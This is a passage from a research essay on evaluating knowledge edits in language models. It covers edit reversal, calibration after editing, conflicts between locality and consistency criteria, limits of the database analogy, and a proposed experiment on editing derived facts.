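This method removes every edit in the matrix. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse chosen edits and keep the rest. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, deleting the largest components preserved the model's answers for only 21% of the edits they wanted to keep. Their method shrinks selected entries within those components and preserved 74%. Editing the chosen facts again, which they tested for comparison, preserved 85%.

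### Confidence after an edit

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, checked this in ten models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, five trained on human feedback and five not. They counted the new answer as correct after each edit and subtracted accuracy from average confidence. A model with 90% accuracy on its edited facts and 60% average confidence would score −0.3, which means it is underconfident.

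On paraphrased questions, ROME and IKE made most of the models less confident relative to their accuracy. Overall calibration on these questions stayed about the same or got worse in many cases, even though accuracy rose. MEND's results were erratic, and it sometimes failed to install the new facts. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods only require the new answer to be more probable than the alternatives, so they don't raise its probability to match how often it is right. Training on human feedback tended to make models overconfident, which partly offset the loss of confidence from editing.

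Good calibration isn't enough to satisfy the credence criterion. Calibration compares averages over many edited facts, so a model could be perfectly calibrated about who holds office and still give Murty the same chance of living in Downing Street as before. Similarly, Hase and colleagues' edits improved the probabilities of the edited facts but not of the facts that depended on them.

### Where the criteria conflict

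Locality tests can penalize a model for correctly inferring a consequence of an edit. CounterFact's locality questions are about other subjects that have the same relation and the same old object as the edited fact. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, one such question could be which country the Colosseum is in, and a model that correctly answered France would lose a point. In an example from Hsueh and colleagues, an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to London, and the model becomes more likely to mention Big Ben when it discusses the museum. They count this as an unintended change, but some increase is reasonable because a museum in London would be much closer to Big Ben.

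Edits can also change too many facts. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. Edits often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edits concerned broad concepts rather than specific details. Adding more training data could make the requested changes contradict the model's other knowledge. To tell an unwanted change from a correct consequence of an edit, a tester needs a list of which facts depend on which, and a locality score alone doesn't provide one.

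The second criterion conflicts with the Bayesian one. Someone who is 80% sure that Sunak is prime minister should become surer when a reliable source confirms it, so an edit that confirms a claim should change nothing only if the model is already nearly certain of that claim.

Propagating an edit to all its consequences can take too much computation. Exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, as Almeida and Casals point out. Even in a simple case where each fact affects ten others, an edit would reach 1,110 facts within three steps. Databases and external memories can avoid much of this work by deriving facts only when someone asks for them, but a weight edit has to install the consequences in advance or rely on the model to work them out when it answers. A practical standard would therefore require only the consequences within a set limit, such as two steps, and would compare methods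 given equal computation.

### Where the comparison with databases fails

A database schema lists the relations and can require that each subject has only one value for a given relation. A language model has no schema, so if an edit adds a profession for someone, nothing in the model determines whether the old one should be removed. Hase and colleagues note that CounterFact treats "actor" as the single right answer for Tom Hanks's profession, while a web search lists 13 professions.

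Database queries are exact, but a model's answer can change with the wording of the question or with whether the model reasons first. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, demonstrated this with edited models. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors to bring back the original answers and placed it before each question. Across three models and five editing methods, with no change to the weights, it recovered 80% of the original answers for facts it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't have contained those answers. A text prefix recovered 49%.

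Between 85% and 97% of these edits had succeeded by the usual tests. After a database overwrites a row, no query on the table can retrieve the old value, but the weight edits seem to have only made the old answers harder to retrieve. The same technique also raised factual recall in unedited models by 54% relative to ordinary questioning, so a model's normal answers don't show everything stored in its weights, even before an edit.

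Finally, a database separates stored facts from derived ones, but a model may have memorized an answer that it could also derive.

Most of the criteria still apply because they can be stated entirely in terms of answers. A tester can check the requested fact, the constraints, the entailed facts and the credences by asking questions, and can test undoing and reordering edits by comparing answers afterwards. But the tester must first fix a procedure, including which wordings to use and whether the model may reason. The threshold for counting an answer as a belief also matters. Suppose a model counts as believing a claim if it gives the matching answer in at least 90% of wordings. If it names Sunak as prime minister in 90% and Murty as his wife in 90%, it may give both answers in only 80%. The model could then believe both facts but not the conclusion that Murty is the prime minister's wife,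 even if it never makes a mistake in combining them.

Criteria that refer to base facts or recorded reasons have no clear meaning for a language model. A belief can't lose all its support if nothing records what supported it, and "translation" means a change to stored tables, which a model doesn't have. "Independent" is also unclear, because two facts can be independent in the world but linked in the weights. A tester can still choose a set of rules, treat some questions as basic, and count each consistent set of answers to them as a translation. The result measures coherence relative to the tester's rules, which may not match how the model stores the facts.

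### An experiment on backward edits

These substitutes are enough to test what happens when someone edits a derived fact. One possible design is as follows:

1. Invent several hundred countries, each with a leader, a rival politician and a spouse for each of them. Train a model on documents that state only these base facts. Because the countries are invented, the model can't have memorized the derived answers.
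2. Keep 200 countries for which the model correctly answers both the base questions and the question about the leader's spouse, in several wordings.
3. For each country, edit a fresh copy of the model so that the rival's spouse becomes the answer to the question about the leader's spouse.
4. In one condition, give only this request. In the other, add that no marriages have changed.
5. Ask the base questions again in separate conversations, with and without reasoning.

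If Johnson is the leader and Sunak the rival, the answers can form four main patterns:

| Who is the leader? | Who is Johnson's wife? | What the edit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak | Carrie Johnson | The office |
| Johnson | Akshata Murty | The marriage |
| Johnson | Carrie Johnson | Only the derived answer |
| Sunak | Akshata Murty | Both base facts, which contradicts the request if marriage is one-to-one |

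The main measure is how often the office changes in each condition. If it changed in 20% of countries without the declaration and 40% with it, the difference would be more than four standard errors. A third condition could state that the leader has not changed, in which case the marriages should change instead.

A prompt or a set of training documents can state the declaration in a sentence, but ROME accepts only triples, so the tester would have to install the existing marriages as additional edits. The score should count only answers that the declaration leaves open. Weight edits can make a model repeat a new name too readily, so the experiment also needs a control edit that installs the same name as the answer to an unrelated question, such as who designed the country's flag.

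ROME changes the output mainly for one key, so it would probably change only the derived answer in both conditions. A capable model that has the request in its prompt and reasons before answering should follow the declaration, and should mention both possibilities when there is no declaration. If the declaration affects which base answers change, holding a complement constant has a practical counterpart in model editing, even though the model has no base table. If it has no effect, the theory of view updates can still help people write complete edit requests, but it doesn't describe how edited models respond to them.
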